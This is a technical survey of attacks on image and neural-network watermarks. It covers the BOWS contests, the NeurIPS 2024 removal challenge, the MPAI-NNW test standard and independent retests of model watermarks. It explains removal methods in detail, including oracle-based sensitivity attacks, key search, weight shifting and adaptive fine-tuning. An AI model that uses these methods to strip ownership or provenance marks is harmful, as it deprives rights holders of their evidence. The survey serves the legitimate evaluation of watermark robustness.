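Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007), in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, describe how they won the first phase. (Scott Craver had also been on the SDMI team.) They set out to learn how the watermark worked before trying to remove it. They damaged the pictures beyond recognition, then ran the detector to see whether the mark was still there. If it was, the mark could not depend on what they had destroyed.

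One picture with a PSNR below 4 decibels still carried the mark. The type of damage it had survived suggested that the scheme divided the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrote each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, as JPEG does. Craver and colleagues then deleted groups of patterns to find which ones carried the mark, and narrowed them down to 12 of the 64, or 49,152 coefficients in each picture.

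They call this extreme survival "super-robustness" and consider it a security weakness, because it reveals how a watermark works. A designer who found the dimming result in a benchmark would probably have seen it as a strength.

To remove the mark, the team enlarged the strongest coefficients until the detector no longer found it. They then restored the coefficients one at a time, keeping each restoration unless the mark became detectable again. In the first picture, changing four of the 49,152 coefficients was enough. Their average PSNR of 39.22 decibels won the phase, even though a few blocks were visibly damaged. They scored well because they concentrated the damage in a few places, but a viewer might well have preferred a slightly rotated picture, which the rules excluded.

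Craver and colleagues later automated part of the process of reverse-engineering a watermark detector. Their program needed about 1,000 queries to estimate a test detector's detection threshold. They say people who know the common designs can reverse-engineer a detector with dozens of queries.

### Learning from yes-or-no answers

Westfeld credits Cox and Linnartz with introducing the sensitivity attack in 1997, eight years before BOWS. In the simplest case, the detector computes a correlation, s = Σ kᵢxᵢ, between the coefficients xᵢ and secret numbers kᵢ, and reports the mark as present if s is above a threshold T. The attacker sees only this yes-or-no result.

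The attacker first weakens the mark until the picture's score is just above the threshold, so that a tiny fall changes the detector's answer. The attacker then raises one coefficient and queries the detector again to learn whether that coefficient's secret number is negative. The distance the coefficient must move before the answer changes shows roughly how large the number is. After enough of these measurements, the attacker returns to the original marked picture and slightly changes all the influential coefficients, each in the direction that lowers the score. The smallest change that brings the score down to the threshold has length (s − T)/‖k‖, where ‖k‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector of secret numbers.

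Random noise is a poor substitute because nearly all of it goes in directions that don't affect the score. With n coefficients, typically only about 1/√n of a random change's length lies along the direction that matters. For the 49,152 coefficients of a BOWS picture, that is about 1/222.

Westfeld's first attempt produced contradictory results. Of 4,096 coefficients he tested, 308 made the mark unreadable both when he raised them and when he lowered them. He thought the scheme's decoder was in effect randomising the boundary, which is a known defence. So he started again with large changes to a few coefficients and tested whether changing another one would let him make all the changes smaller.

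After about 2,500 queries, he reached 49 decibels on the strawberry. After about 100,000 queries per picture, he had removed the mark from all three at 57 to 61 decibels. No pixel changed by more than four levels, and about 95% did not change at all. This is about as much damage as rounding pixel values to whole numbers, which gives about 59 decibels. The attack scored about 40 decibels higher than noise, which means the typical change was about a hundred times smaller.

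At the original limit of 40 queries a day, 100,000 queries would have taken nearly seven years from one address. Westfeld started this attack after the organisers had published the watermarking method, but concluded that he could have reached the same quality without knowing the method. Piva and Barni found that sensitivity attacks were the most successful in the contest.

### A second contest, with countermeasures

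BOWS-2 ran from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society. Its watermark, described in *Broken Arrows* (Furon and Bas, 2008), is zero-bit, meaning that it carries no message and the detector only decides whether it is present. The detector converts a picture into a secret list of numbers and declares the mark present if the list falls inside a narrow cone around one of several secret directions. Furon and Bas made the shapes of these regions irregular and partly random to improve security. They tested the scheme on 2,000 images with ordinary processing and considered the results a promising basis for the challenge.

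Fuchun Xie and co-authors report in an abstract in the SPIE Digital Library that the watermark proved very robust in the first episode of BOWS-2, when entrants had 30 queries a day. The organisers lifted the limit for the second episode to allow sensitivity attacks. In *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009), Westfeld describes how he got around the countermeasures. During the second and third episodes, attackers could also study many pictures marked with the same key, which exposed further flaws.

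The watermark was the same throughout, so attackers' later success probably owes much to the change in access, though they also had more time. Xie and co-authors later reported that a different embedding method and new settings were enough to stop the published attacks. That result covers only known attacks, which by then were another fixed list.

### Erasing the Invisible

In 2024 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest called Erasing the Invisible. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding et al., 2025) reports that 298 teams made 2,722 submissions. The contest had a black-box track, in which entrants got only the watermarked images, and a beige-box track, in which they also knew the watermarking methods. On average, the top five teams in the two tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the images while keeping high visual quality.

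Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues won both tracks, each of which had 300 pictures to clean. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) reports that they removed 95.7% of the marks in the black-box track and 96.3% in the beige-box track, at a threshold that allowed one false alarm in 1,000. Knowing the watermarking methods made little difference to these rates, but the tracks used different pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that knowledge.

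Entrants could query the leaderboard five times a day in each track. They submitted a whole folder of pictures and received a composite score, according to Erasing the Invisible's *Competition 101*. That is far too little feedback for a sensitivity attack on each picture, but it helps entrants choose settings.

Half of the beige-box pictures carried a version of the neural mark StegaStamp. Shamshad and colleagues used a public StegaStamp model to mark 1,000 pictures of their own twice, once with a random message and once with every bit of that message reversed. They then trained a network to turn the first version into the second. Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor, and they needed neither the contest's detector nor any secret key. The other half carried a version of Tree-Ring, which was disrupted by a sideways shift of a few pixels, the kind of misalignment StirMark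 had used to defeat marks a quarter of a century earlier.

In the black-box track, the team sorted the pictures into four groups: those with odd borders, those with circles in their frequency spectrum, those with squares in it, and those with no visible traces. They then used image generators to redraw the pictures, with different settings for each group. Like Craver's team, they had worked out something about the hidden designs, but this time from the pictures themselves.

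The removal rates depend partly on the scoring rule. The published totals match √(A² + Q²), where A is the share of pictures still detected and Q combines eight measures of quality loss. A team could therefore improve its total by leaving a few marks and doing less damage to the pictures. An earlier version of the winners' beige-box attack left 2.3% of marks detectable, but the winners accepted 3.7% to get better pictures. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes an entry that removed all 150 StegaStamp marks and finished fifth.

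According to the Erasing the Invisible website, human judges chose the winners to prevent teams from exploiting weaknesses in the quality measures. This was an improvement on BOWS. On StegaStamp images, the winning method had a PSNR of about 28 decibels, below the BOWS minimum.

### What attackers could do without the detector

Some entrants in the first BOWS contest used thousands of queries, while others used few or none. *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007) summarises several of the attacks. A French team (Le Guelvouit, Furon and Cayre) learned the secret design through what they called social engineering, and used it to choose the most damaging mixture of scaling and noise. Earl ran a faster sensitivity attack that concentrated on the changes people would notice least. Westfeld had succeeded earlier by smoothing blocky traces the watermark had left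 in the pictures.

Comesaña and Pérez-González found the key. Pérez-González was on the steering committee, so they did not compete, and they used only public information about the scheme. Public code for the scheme took a single number as its key. They tried one number after another on the three pictures until all three gave the same message, "BOWS*". The search took nine days on a shared computer. They then wrote a message with a different last character over the original and kept only as much of the change as they needed.

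| Attack on the BOWS mark | What the attacker relied on | PSNR in decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing blocky traces (Westfeld) | Queries to find which wave patterns held the mark | 32–36 |
| Tuned scaling and noise (Le Guelvouit's team) | The leaked design | 34–35, two pictures |
| Fast sensitivity attack (Earl) | About 1,500 queries | 35–38 |
| Enlarging a few coefficients (Craver's team) | Queries to find the design, then to choose coefficients | 39 on average |
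| Key search (Comesaña and Pérez-González) | The published design, public code and a short key | 54–57 |
| Full sensitivity attack (Westfeld) | About 100,000 queries per picture | 57–61 |

Attackers could meet the 30-decibel limit without querying the detector heavily, and extra queries mostly improved image quality. The key search was an exception, but a longer key would have prevented it.

Because they had the key, Comesaña and Pérez-González could also run a detector on their own computers as often as they liked. They used it for a sensitivity attack that assumed nothing about the watermark's design, and reached 56 to 58 decibels. When a reviewer copied the attacked pictures from the paper's PDF, the detector found the mark again. Comesaña and Pérez-González reproduced this for two of the three pictures, and a standard noise filter made the mark detectable again in all three. The filtering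 had apparently weakened the attack more than the mark. An attack that stops just past the detection threshold can leave much of the mark in place, so an owner may still detect it by filtering the picture first.

Attackers who have few queries can sometimes use marked examples instead. Quiring and Rieck (2018), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, trained a network to imitate the Broken Arrows detector from 13,050 marked and 13,050 unmarked pictures. The imitation correctly classified only 87% of one test set and 75% of another. They still removed every mark from 225 pictures in each set by attacking the imitation and using the real detector as a check, at averages of 38.8 and 35.6 decibels. They describe this as comparable to results from BOWS-2. The method requires an owner to have marked thousands of pictures with one key, and the test pictures were only 128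 pixels wide, which leaves little room for a mark.

Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, varied how much access attackers had. They put Broken Arrows and two recent neural marks, Video Seal and TrustMark, on 200 larger pictures at equal strength, with a threshold that allowed one false alarm in a million. Attackers who knew everything about the neural detectors removed those marks with a PSNR close to 60 decibels. Removing every Broken Arrows mark lowered the PSNR to about 40 decibels, although these attackers also had the key. When attackers got yes-or-no answers from the detector and could make 2,000 queries per picture, Broken Arrows still had an advantage of nearly 15 decibels, so removing it required changing the pixels more than five times as much.

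Without any feedback, the three schemes were much closer in robustness. Attackers had to lower the PSNR to 30 decibels or less to erase any of them, and Video Seal was slightly more robust than the other two. JPEG compression at an extremely low quality setting was the only ordinary processing that worked. The test left out rotation, cropping and other geometric changes, which had easily defeated the BOWS mark. Gesny and Giboulot have also published with Furon, who helped design Broken Arrows, but giving attackers the key to Broken Arrows made the comparison harder for that older scheme.

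## The standard attack lists used on weight watermarks

Weight watermarks now have a close counterpart of StirMark in MPAI-NNW, a specification for testing watermarks in neural networks. It consists of a procedure and a list of attacks with set ranges of strength. MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence), a non-profit standards body founded in 2020, wrote the specification, and the engineering association IEEE approved it in November 2023 as IEEE 3304-2023. MPAI later extended the procedure to fingerprints, and IEEE (2026) published Version 1 of that specification in June as IEEE 3309-2026. The latest text is version 1.1 of MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025). The likeness to image testing reflects the method's origins, since MPAI (2026), in its February newsletter, describes watermarking as "inherited from the multimedia realm".

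### The MPAI procedure

The tester starts with M unmarked networks and D payloads of an agreed length. Embedding every payload in every network gives M × D marked networks, which are tested along with the M unmarked ones. The tester applies one modification, at one strength, to all of them, runs the detector on each, and counts the missed marks and false alarms. If the watermark carries a message, the tester also calculates the share of its symbols (usually bits) that came out wrong. The tester repeats this process for other strengths and then for other modifications.

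MPAI calculates its false-alarm ratio by dividing the number of false alarms by the total number of networks, not by the number of unmarked ones, which makes the ratio easy to misread. With ten payloads, only one network in eleven is unmarked, so a detector that always reported a mark would have a false-alarm ratio of 9%. Multiplying the ratio by D + 1, where D is the number of payloads, gives the usual false-alarm rate. Sample size also limits these tests. Image testers can easily use thousands of pictures, but every extra network has to be trained, and a few dozen networks are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

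Kutter and Petitcolas fixed how much a mark could damage the picture before they compared robustness. MPAI's standard tests separately how embedding affects a network's performance, and sets no common level for that effect. Its robustness procedure doesn't require the tester to measure performance after the attack, so an attack setting that ruins the network counts the same as one that leaves it working. The procedure has no pass mark, and the tester runs only the modifications that an interested party, such as the developer or a customer, has requested. Knowing that a watermark was tested to the standard therefore isn't enough to know which attacks it faced.

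MPAI assumes that the tester knows the watermarking method, as an adaptive attacker would, but its procedure has no step in which the tester could use that knowledge.

### Seven modifications and their image counterparts

The current list has seven modifications. Adding Gaussian noise changes each weight in one or more layers by a random amount. Pruning counts as two modifications because one version removes the smallest weights and the other removes weights picked at random. Quantization rounds the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced levels. Fine-tuning continues training for extra epochs (passes through the training data). Knowledge distillation trains a new network to imitate the marked network's answers. Overwriting embeds more watermarks with random payloads.

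Most of these have a rough equivalent among the attacks on images. The ranges in the table are those of MPAI's current version.

| Attack on an image | Nearest attack on weights | Range in the MPAI list |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Gaussian noise | 0.1 to 0.3 times the standard deviation of the layer's weights |
| Lossy compression | Quantization | 32 bits per weight down to 2 |
| Filtering out faint detail | Pruning the smallest weights | 1% to 90%, or up to 99.99% of a single layer |
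| Blanking scattered pixels | Random pruning | 1% to 10% of weights |
| Adding a second mark | Overwriting | 2 to 4 further marks |
| Regeneration | Knowledge distillation | 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples, 1 to 100 epochs |
| No close counterpart | Fine-tuning | Up to half the original number of epochs |
| Shifting, rotating or bending | Reordering neurons | Not listed |
| Changing the contrast | Rescaling weights and compensating in the next layer | Not listed |

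Of the paired attacks, regeneration and distillation are the least alike. Regeneration usually keeps a picture's composition, whereas distillation trains a second network, with its own weights, to imitate the first. A mark held only in the first network's weights has no obvious way to reach the second's.

De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *A hitchhiker's guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness*, applied the image researchers' classes of attack to weight watermarks. They classed reordering neurons as a geometric attack because, like StirMark's distortions, it moves the mark without erasing it. They complained that developers had tested weight watermarks only against the "mundane modifications" of a network's normal life and had implicitly assumed that nobody would attack the mark on purpose. The developers of the three methods they reviewed had each used a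 different short list of tests: fine-tuning and pruning; fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting; and fine-tuning and quantization.

An earlier MPAI requirements document listed "weight random permutation" as a possible modification and illustrated how to reorder one layer and rearrange the next so that the network's outputs stay the same. Permutation was the only listed attack guaranteed to leave the outputs unchanged, but the list MPAI adopted omits it, and version 1.1 includes neither permutation nor rescaling. Between the draft and the adopted list, MPAI also widened the range for pruning small weights from 5–60% to 1–90% and added distillation.

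### Results for three technologies

In a companion document, NNW-TEC, MPAI (2026) applied its methods to three technologies. The first, No-Constraint Traceability (NCT), writes chosen values at secret positions in the network and later checks how closely the values there correlate with the ones it wrote. It can also serve as a fingerprint by recording the existing values instead of writing new ones. The second is the weight watermark of Uchida and colleagues, and the third is the trigger-set watermark from *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. The robustness tests used two small image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet8, trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs.

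The table shows selected results, with VGG16 first and ResNet8 second in each cell. Damage is the percentage rise in the network's error rate, so 100% means twice as many mistakes.

| Attack | Uchida mark: wrong bits | Rise in errors | Trigger set: agreed answers | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.1 | 0 / 0 | 1.7% / 19% | 100% / 77% | 0.6% / 13% |
| Noise, 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 67% / 240% | 66% / 10% | 71% / 280% |
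| Noise, 1 | 0 / 0 | 407% / 354% | 9% / 8% | 597% / 264% |
| Fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 0 / 0 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Quantization, 4 bits | 0 / 0 | 9.4% / 13% | 99% / 54% | 10% / 39% |
| Quantization, 2 bits | 0 / 0 | 765% / 345% | 12% / 12% | 683% / 249% |
| Pruning, smallest 20% | 0 / 0 | 0.5% / 3.1% | 100% / 95% | 2% / 16% |
| Pruning, smallest 50% | 0 / 0 | 10.9% / 73% | 93% / 30% | 15% / 161% |
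| Pruning, smallest 90% | 0 / 0 | 763% / 372% | 14% / 10% | 682% / 273% |

(MPAI's VGG16 columns for pruning the trigger-set model are evidently swapped, as they would otherwise show 600% of the answers agreeing. The table above puts them back.)

The Uchida mark didn't lose a single bit under any of these attacks, even when the network's accuracy had fallen to chance. This is largely due to its design. Averaging a layer of 64 filters shrinks independent noise eightfold, and setting the smallest weights to zero hardly changes the sums that encode the message. Surviving these attacks isn't evidence that the mark is secure, just as it wasn't for the BOWS mark, which the detector could still find in a nearly black picture. If every attack on a list destroys the network before it damages the mark, the test can't rank good marks or show what would happen under an attack that changed the sums but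 left the network intact.

The trigger-set mark did fail at the strongest settings. MPAI counts it as present if more than 40% of the trigger images get the agreed answer, and both networks fell below that, although the accompanying text says the mark was successfully retrieved. Of the attacks that defeated the mark, pruning half of ResNet8's weights damaged the network least. ResNet8's error rate stops rising at about 270–280%, which probably corresponds to the 90% error of pure guessing. If so, the half-pruned network was already getting about 60% of images wrong. These results therefore fit MPAI's overall conclusion that the marks can be read until the network's performance drops.

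For NCT, MPAI used a 5% significance level, which lets about one unmarked network in twenty pass by chance. That is far too lenient to support an accusation of theft, but the measured correlations would also have passed a strict threshold. The lowest was 0.610 over 512 values, nearly 14 standard deviations above the average for unrelated values. Embedding more values can make the network less accurate. When MPAI embedded 16,144 of them in ResNet8 at epoch 90, the network made nearly three times as many errors.

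MPAI didn't report results for every attack on its own list. NNW-TEC has no figures for random pruning or distillation, and it covers overwriting only for NCT. Overwriting had badly damaged the Uchida mark in its designers' own preliminary experiments, so MPAI left out the test most likely to have hurt that mark. The standard allows fine-tuning for up to half as many epochs as the original training, but MPAI fine-tuned for ten at most. It inserted some NCT marks at epoch 90, so the original training must have lasted at least 90 epochs, and ten is at most about a ninth of that.

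MPAI notes that developers may use cryptographic tools to protect a watermark against malicious behaviour, but leaves such tools out of scope. The results therefore don't show whether an opponent could forge a mark or recover its key. Both NCT and the Uchida mark depend on the positions of weights, so the missing permutation test matters for both.

### Researchers who choose their own lists

Most recent papers on model watermarks test fine-tuning and pruning, but they define these attacks differently and vary in which others they add. *DeepTracer* (2025), for example, tests four kinds of fine-tuning, along with pruning, quantization and transfer to a new task. It reports that fine-tuning only the last layer damages the watermark less than fine-tuning all layers. *ComMark* (2025) uses this milder form of fine-tuning, training only the last layer for 100 epochs.

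*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) adds collusion, in which several customers compare their differently marked copies to find where the marks are. *SEW* (2026), which is about a trigger-set method, uses six removal attacks, including several that try to find hidden triggers and train the network to forget them. Its experiments mostly use the default settings from the attacks' original code rather than settings tuned to the watermark.

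NeuralMark is a good example of a weight watermark with its own attack list. Yao, Song and Jin (2025) designed it in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* to resist forging and overwriting. They start with a random key matrix, as Uchida and colleagues did, but run it through a hash function, which turns any input into a string of bits that changes unpredictably if the input changes at all. The resulting 256 bits are both the watermark and the guide to where it goes. The program lines up the bits, repeated as often as necessary, with the weights of a layer and keeps only the weights that fall on a 1. After four rounds of this, about a sixteenth of the weights remain. The program averages these in groups and trains the watermark into the averages.

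An opponent with a different key gets a different watermark and therefore selects mostly different weights. The hash also prevents an opponent from looking at the model and then choosing a matrix that yields any message they want, because each change to the matrix changes the message it has to yield.

Yao and colleagues tested NeuralMark against forging, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning. They assume the attacker knows which layers contain the watermark and has the original training data, but can train for only 100 epochs, half as many as the owner used. At the conference version's threshold of 88.29%, at least 227 of the 256 bits must match, which would happen by chance less than once in 2¹²⁸ attempts.

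For the overwriting attack, Yao and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on a new set of photographs while embedding the attacker's mark. They varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the strength of the attacker's mark relative to the owner's. The table compares NeuralMark with their version of the Uchida mark on a network trained first on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and then on CIFAR-10. The figures come from the 2026 conference version of their paper.

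| Strength of new mark | Learning rate | NeuralMark: matching bits | Accuracy | Uchida mark: matching bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 100% | 93.65% | 100% | 93.30% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 100% | 93.53% | 94.53% | 92.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 100% | 93.09% | 53.90% | 92.89% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 99.60% | 91.76% | 73.04% | 92.17% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 92.18% | 91.58% | 62.10% | 91.79% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50.78% | 75.2% | 47.26% | 79.68% |

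Overwriting at ordinary strength left every bit of the Uchida mark readable. At 1,000 times that strength, it left the bits little more accurate than chance, and the network lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. MPAI's list specifies how many marks the tester adds but not how strongly to embed them, so a tester could follow it and get either result. The list also sets the number of fine-tuning epochs but not the learning rate.

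Some of the apparent removals again depend on the threshold. The Uchida watermark fails Yao and colleagues' test with 73.04% of its bits matching, but 187 matches out of 256 is more than seven standard deviations above chance.

NeuralMark clearly did better in these tests, but they skip the most interesting range, learning rates between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, 236 bits still matched, and ten more errors would have put the mark below the threshold. The next setting, 0.1, ruined both the mark and the network. The mark stops passing somewhere between the two, and the network's accuracy at that point would show how much performance an attacker must sacrifice to remove it. Yao and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the strength of the new mark separately in this table, so it has no result for a very strong new mark combined with a higher learning rate.

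Fine-tuning all the weights at a learning rate of 0.001 left every bit of NeuralMark intact. At 0.01, 96.87% of the bits still matched, but without the averaging step only 81.64% did, which would have counted as a failure. To test pruning, Yao and colleagues zeroed random weights in the marked layer. After they zeroed 80% of them, 99.21% of the bits still matched, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 had fallen to 9.85%. MPAI's random pruning stops at 10% and applies to the whole network, so "robust to pruning" means different things in the two tests.

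The forging comparison is uneven because Yao and colleagues attacked the two watermarks differently. They trained counterfeit keys against the Uchida mark, and these matched its network perfectly. Against NeuralMark, they used ten random forgeries, which matched about half the bits. They argue that NeuralMark's hash makes training such forgeries infeasible. If so, random tries are about the best an attacker can do, but the experiment doesn't test whether the hash prevents training.

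NeuralMark was embedded in 13 kinds of network, including two sizes of the language model GPT-2, without much loss of performance. The removal tests used only two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18. They didn't include noise, quantization, distillation or reordering. The lack of a reordering test matters because NeuralMark also chooses its weights by position.

### The case for a fixed list

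These differences are a good argument for a common list. MPAI justifies its specification by saying that the evaluation is neutral between technologies, uses objective measures and can be reproduced. It also supplies reference software for image classifiers. A developer provides functions that embed and read the mark, and anybody with the software can then run the same attacks on a rival's method. Without a shared standard like this, a buyer comparing NeuralMark with *ComMark* would have to work out that their fine-tuning results came from different attacks. Yao and colleagues' overwriting results suggest that the list should specify more settings, including the learning rate and the strength of the new mark.

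People also make the listed modifications to models for ordinary reasons. A company may quantize a network to fit it on a phone, or fine-tune it for a new task, without knowing that it carries a watermark. MPAI's uses for watermarks include identifying a network and checking whether somebody has altered it, and neither depends on theft. When ResNet8 was quantized to four bits, only 54% of the agreed trigger-set answers survived, uncomfortably close to the 40% threshold. An owner who expected customers to compress the network that far would want to know this before choosing the method.

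A shared list should also make it harder for developers to leave out tests that their method would fail. That benefit depends on reporting results for every attack on the list, which MPAI itself didn't do in NNW-TEC. IP Paris (2026) already uses the standard to market TatouAI, a model watermark from Télécom SudParis. The department behind TatouAI takes part in MPAI's standards work. The leaflet advertises laboratory testing with the IEEE 3309 evaluation and "no-impact on the performance" of the network, but it gives no attack strengths or error rates, so a prospective customer would have to ask for them.

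## Retests of model watermarks with wider and adaptive attacks

A more direct remedy for selective testing is for someone with no scheme of their own in the comparison to repeat the tests. Lukas and colleagues did this for eleven schemes that their developers had called robust. The 29 attacks they surveyed were known ways to remove watermarks, known ways to train or copy a network that nobody had tried on watermarks, and a few new attacks designed against particular schemes.

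Three of the eleven schemes put the mark inside the network. Uchida and colleagues' scheme and a close relative, DeepMarks, put it in the weights, while DeepSigns puts it in the activations, the numbers that pass between layers as the network processes a picture. Seven others are trigger-set watermarks, including the one from *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. The eleventh, DAWN, protects a model that customers can only query. The owner's server is set to give wrong answers to a small share of queries, and a copy trained on those answers reproduces the mistakes.

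### The rules of the comparison

Lukas and colleagues watermarked networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered the watermark's score below the detection threshold and reduced the network's accuracy by at most five percentage points.

The original papers hadn't given a usable way to set the threshold, so Lukas and colleagues generated 100 random keys for each scheme and tried them on unmarked networks (30 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet). They set the threshold so that about 5% of such trials would pass by chance, which for the Uchida mark was 58 matching bits out of 100.

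Like the 5% level in MPAI's test of NCT, this threshold is too lenient to support an accusation of theft, but it favours the watermarks in this comparison. At five standard deviations above chance, the owner would need 75 matching bits, so the attacker would have fewer bits to flip. Marks that failed the lenient threshold would also fail this stricter one, and some that passed might fail it too.

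Each side could also choose its settings. For example, an owner might embed a mark weakly or strongly. One attack removes the weak mark and leaves a network with 92% accuracy, but fails against the strong mark. Another attack removes either mark and leaves 90% accuracy. The owner should therefore choose the strong mark, which limits the attacker to 90%. Lukas and colleagues tabulated the outcomes of such choices for every scheme and looked for the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change. This let them rule out poor setup as the only reason a mark failed, within the handful of settings they tried.

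The attackers had plenty of data. They could use a third of the training photographs to modify the marked network, or all of them, without the labels, to train a copy.

### What removed the marks

Each of the eleven marks failed against at least one attack. Combining transfer learning with label smoothing removed every mark on both datasets, which no single attack did.

In retraining, the attacker trains a new network to reproduce the marked network's answers. Transfer learning is a variant that saves time by starting from a network already trained on other pictures, in this case a public one from Google. Label smoothing mixes each answer with an even spread over all the classes, so the copy follows the marked network less exactly.

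On a graphics processor rented at 43 cents an hour, training the ImageNet network from scratch took about 100 hours and cost $43. Transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. Neither figure includes the cost of collecting pictures, which may be the larger obstacle. On CIFAR-10, transfer learning needed about 5,000 unlabelled pictures and retraining about 20,000, but on ImageNet both needed at least 500,000. Copying with unrelated pictures from another collection mostly failed, because almost all the marks survived on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet copies were too inaccurate to be useful.

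The best attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by at most three on ImageNet, below the limit of five. The three-point loss came from attacking the entangled watermark, a trigger-set mark. Its designers train the network to process the secret inputs much as it processes ordinary ones, so removing the mark tends to harm the network's performance on ordinary inputs.

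### The Uchida mark under attack

Lukas and colleagues' results for the Uchida mark show how much can depend on the choice of attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing all the weights far from their values, then fine-tuning | Survived | Survived |
| Searching for hidden triggers and training them away | Survived | Survived |
| Reordering neurons | Survived | Survived |
| Weight shifting | Removed | Removed |
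| Copying with unrelated pictures | Removed | Copy too inaccurate |
| Retraining | Removed | Removed |
| Transfer learning | Removed | Removed |

Some of the early successes were against attacks that posed little threat to the mark, such as a search for triggers, which it does not have. Reordering could do little because the mark was in the network's first layer, whose inputs are the picture's three colour channels, and averaging the filters cancels any change in their order. But the mark also survived fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and overwriting at the settings tried. Of the attacks that modified the network rather than copying it, only weight shifting removed the mark.

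Lukas and colleagues designed weight shifting for this scheme and DeepMarks. The owner of a Uchida mark reads only the average W̄ of a layer's filters, and each bit depends on whether a sum is positive or negative. Reversing the sign of every weight would therefore turn every bit into its opposite, but would also badly damage the network. Weight shifting is a milder version of this. It replaces each filter Wᵢ with

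Wᵢ − λ₁W̄ − λ₂A,

where A is random noise, and then trains the network for a few more epochs to win back the lost accuracy. The new average is (1 − λ₁)W̄, apart from the noise. The differences between the filters, which the network presumably needs more, stay the same.

Lukas and colleagues set λ₁ to 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on ImageNet, so the old average reappears with its sign reversed. They added no noise on ImageNet, so every bit was wrong before the extra training began. If owners had also checked for reversed messages, they might have identified some of these networks, as well as the attacked picture Girl in 2001. An attacker who expected this check could aim for an average near zero instead.

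The experiment put the watermark at a disadvantage by using small layers, with 432 weights on CIFAR-10 and 9,408 on ImageNet. These sizes match first layers with 16 and 64 filters, so averaging across the filters leaves only 27 and 147 numbers to carry the message, compared with 576 in most of Uchida and colleagues' own tests. A larger layer had helped against overwriting, but it would probably help less against weight shifting, which acts directly on the average, however many numbers it contains.

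### Too short or too fixed

These results are consistent with two criticisms of the developers' tests. The tests may have included too few attacks, so that adding more published ones would have exposed the weakness. Or any fixed list of attacks may be inadequate, because an attacker can design a new one after reading how the watermark works.

For trigger-set marks, the evidence points mostly to short lists. All seven fell on both datasets to training methods that other researchers had already published, such as retraining and transfer learning. A tester who knew nothing about the individual schemes could have found this out. DAWN is the main exception. On CIFAR-10, the only attack that removed it was one designed for it, which asks about several slightly altered versions of each picture and averages the answers, so that a deliberate mistake on one version tends to wash out. (Lukas and colleagues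 also write that transfer learning removed all marks on CIFAR-10, but their table of results has DAWN surviving it.)

Weight watermarks are a harder case, because the answer depends on whether copying counts as removal. As with distillation, there was no reason to expect the Uchida mark to appear in the copy's weights. If the copy has a different architecture, the owner's key may not fit the layer. Uchida and colleagues hadn't said whether their claim of robustness covered copying. The distinction matters little to an owner who loses a valuable model this way, but the failure was predictable without an experiment. If copying is excluded, the history is much closer to that of template removal in images, because the Uchida mark passed a long list of general attacks and then failed against the one attack that used knowledge of how the owner reads it.

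Weight shifting also needed fewer resources than copying did. The attacker used a third of the training pictures and five or ten epochs of extra training. On ImageNet, Lukas and colleagues could remove watermarks inside the network faster than any other kind. So even when a longer list of attacks would have shown that a watermark can be removed, an adaptive attack can show that removing it takes far fewer resources.

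A watermark can also pass a test misleadingly because the tester included the right attack but ran it too weakly. Overwriting did not remove the Uchida mark in Lukas and colleagues' test, but the much stronger version that Yao and colleagues used did, with little loss of accuracy. Only 138 of the 256 bits still matched, fewer than the roughly 141 that even a threshold as lenient as Lukas and colleagues' would require. Overwriting had been a known attack since 2017, when Uchida and colleagues tried it themselves.

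### Attacks that developers had already tried

Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, found more evidence of weak testing. They checked which of six existing attacks the developers of 11 trigger-set schemes had tried. For ten of the schemes, the developers had tried three or fewer, and for one of those ten they had tried none. Only the developers of the entangled watermark had tested against copying.

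Lee and colleagues then used each scheme to mark networks for five image datasets, producing 55 marked networks. Their attackers had less data than those in Lukas and colleagues' study, with only half of a test set and pictures from another dataset that they labelled using the stolen network. Every scheme failed against at least five of the nine attacks, on at least one dataset each. These included at least two existing attacks and two adaptive ones. Five or six of the schemes (the paper gives both numbers) failed against a type of attack that their developers had reported that the schemes survived.

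The adaptive attackers knew how a scheme makes its secret inputs but did not have the inputs themselves. They trained a second network to produce imitations, then fine-tuned the marked network to answer these differently. For a scheme that adds a fixed pattern of noise to ordinary pictures, the marked network on CIFAR-10 kept 99% of its agreed answers after ordinary fine-tuning but 4% after adaptive fine-tuning. Knowing the scheme didn't always help, because some kinds of secret input were hard to imitate. For a scheme that adds visible content to pictures of road signs, the network kept 54% of its agreed answers after adaptive fine-tuning and less than 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

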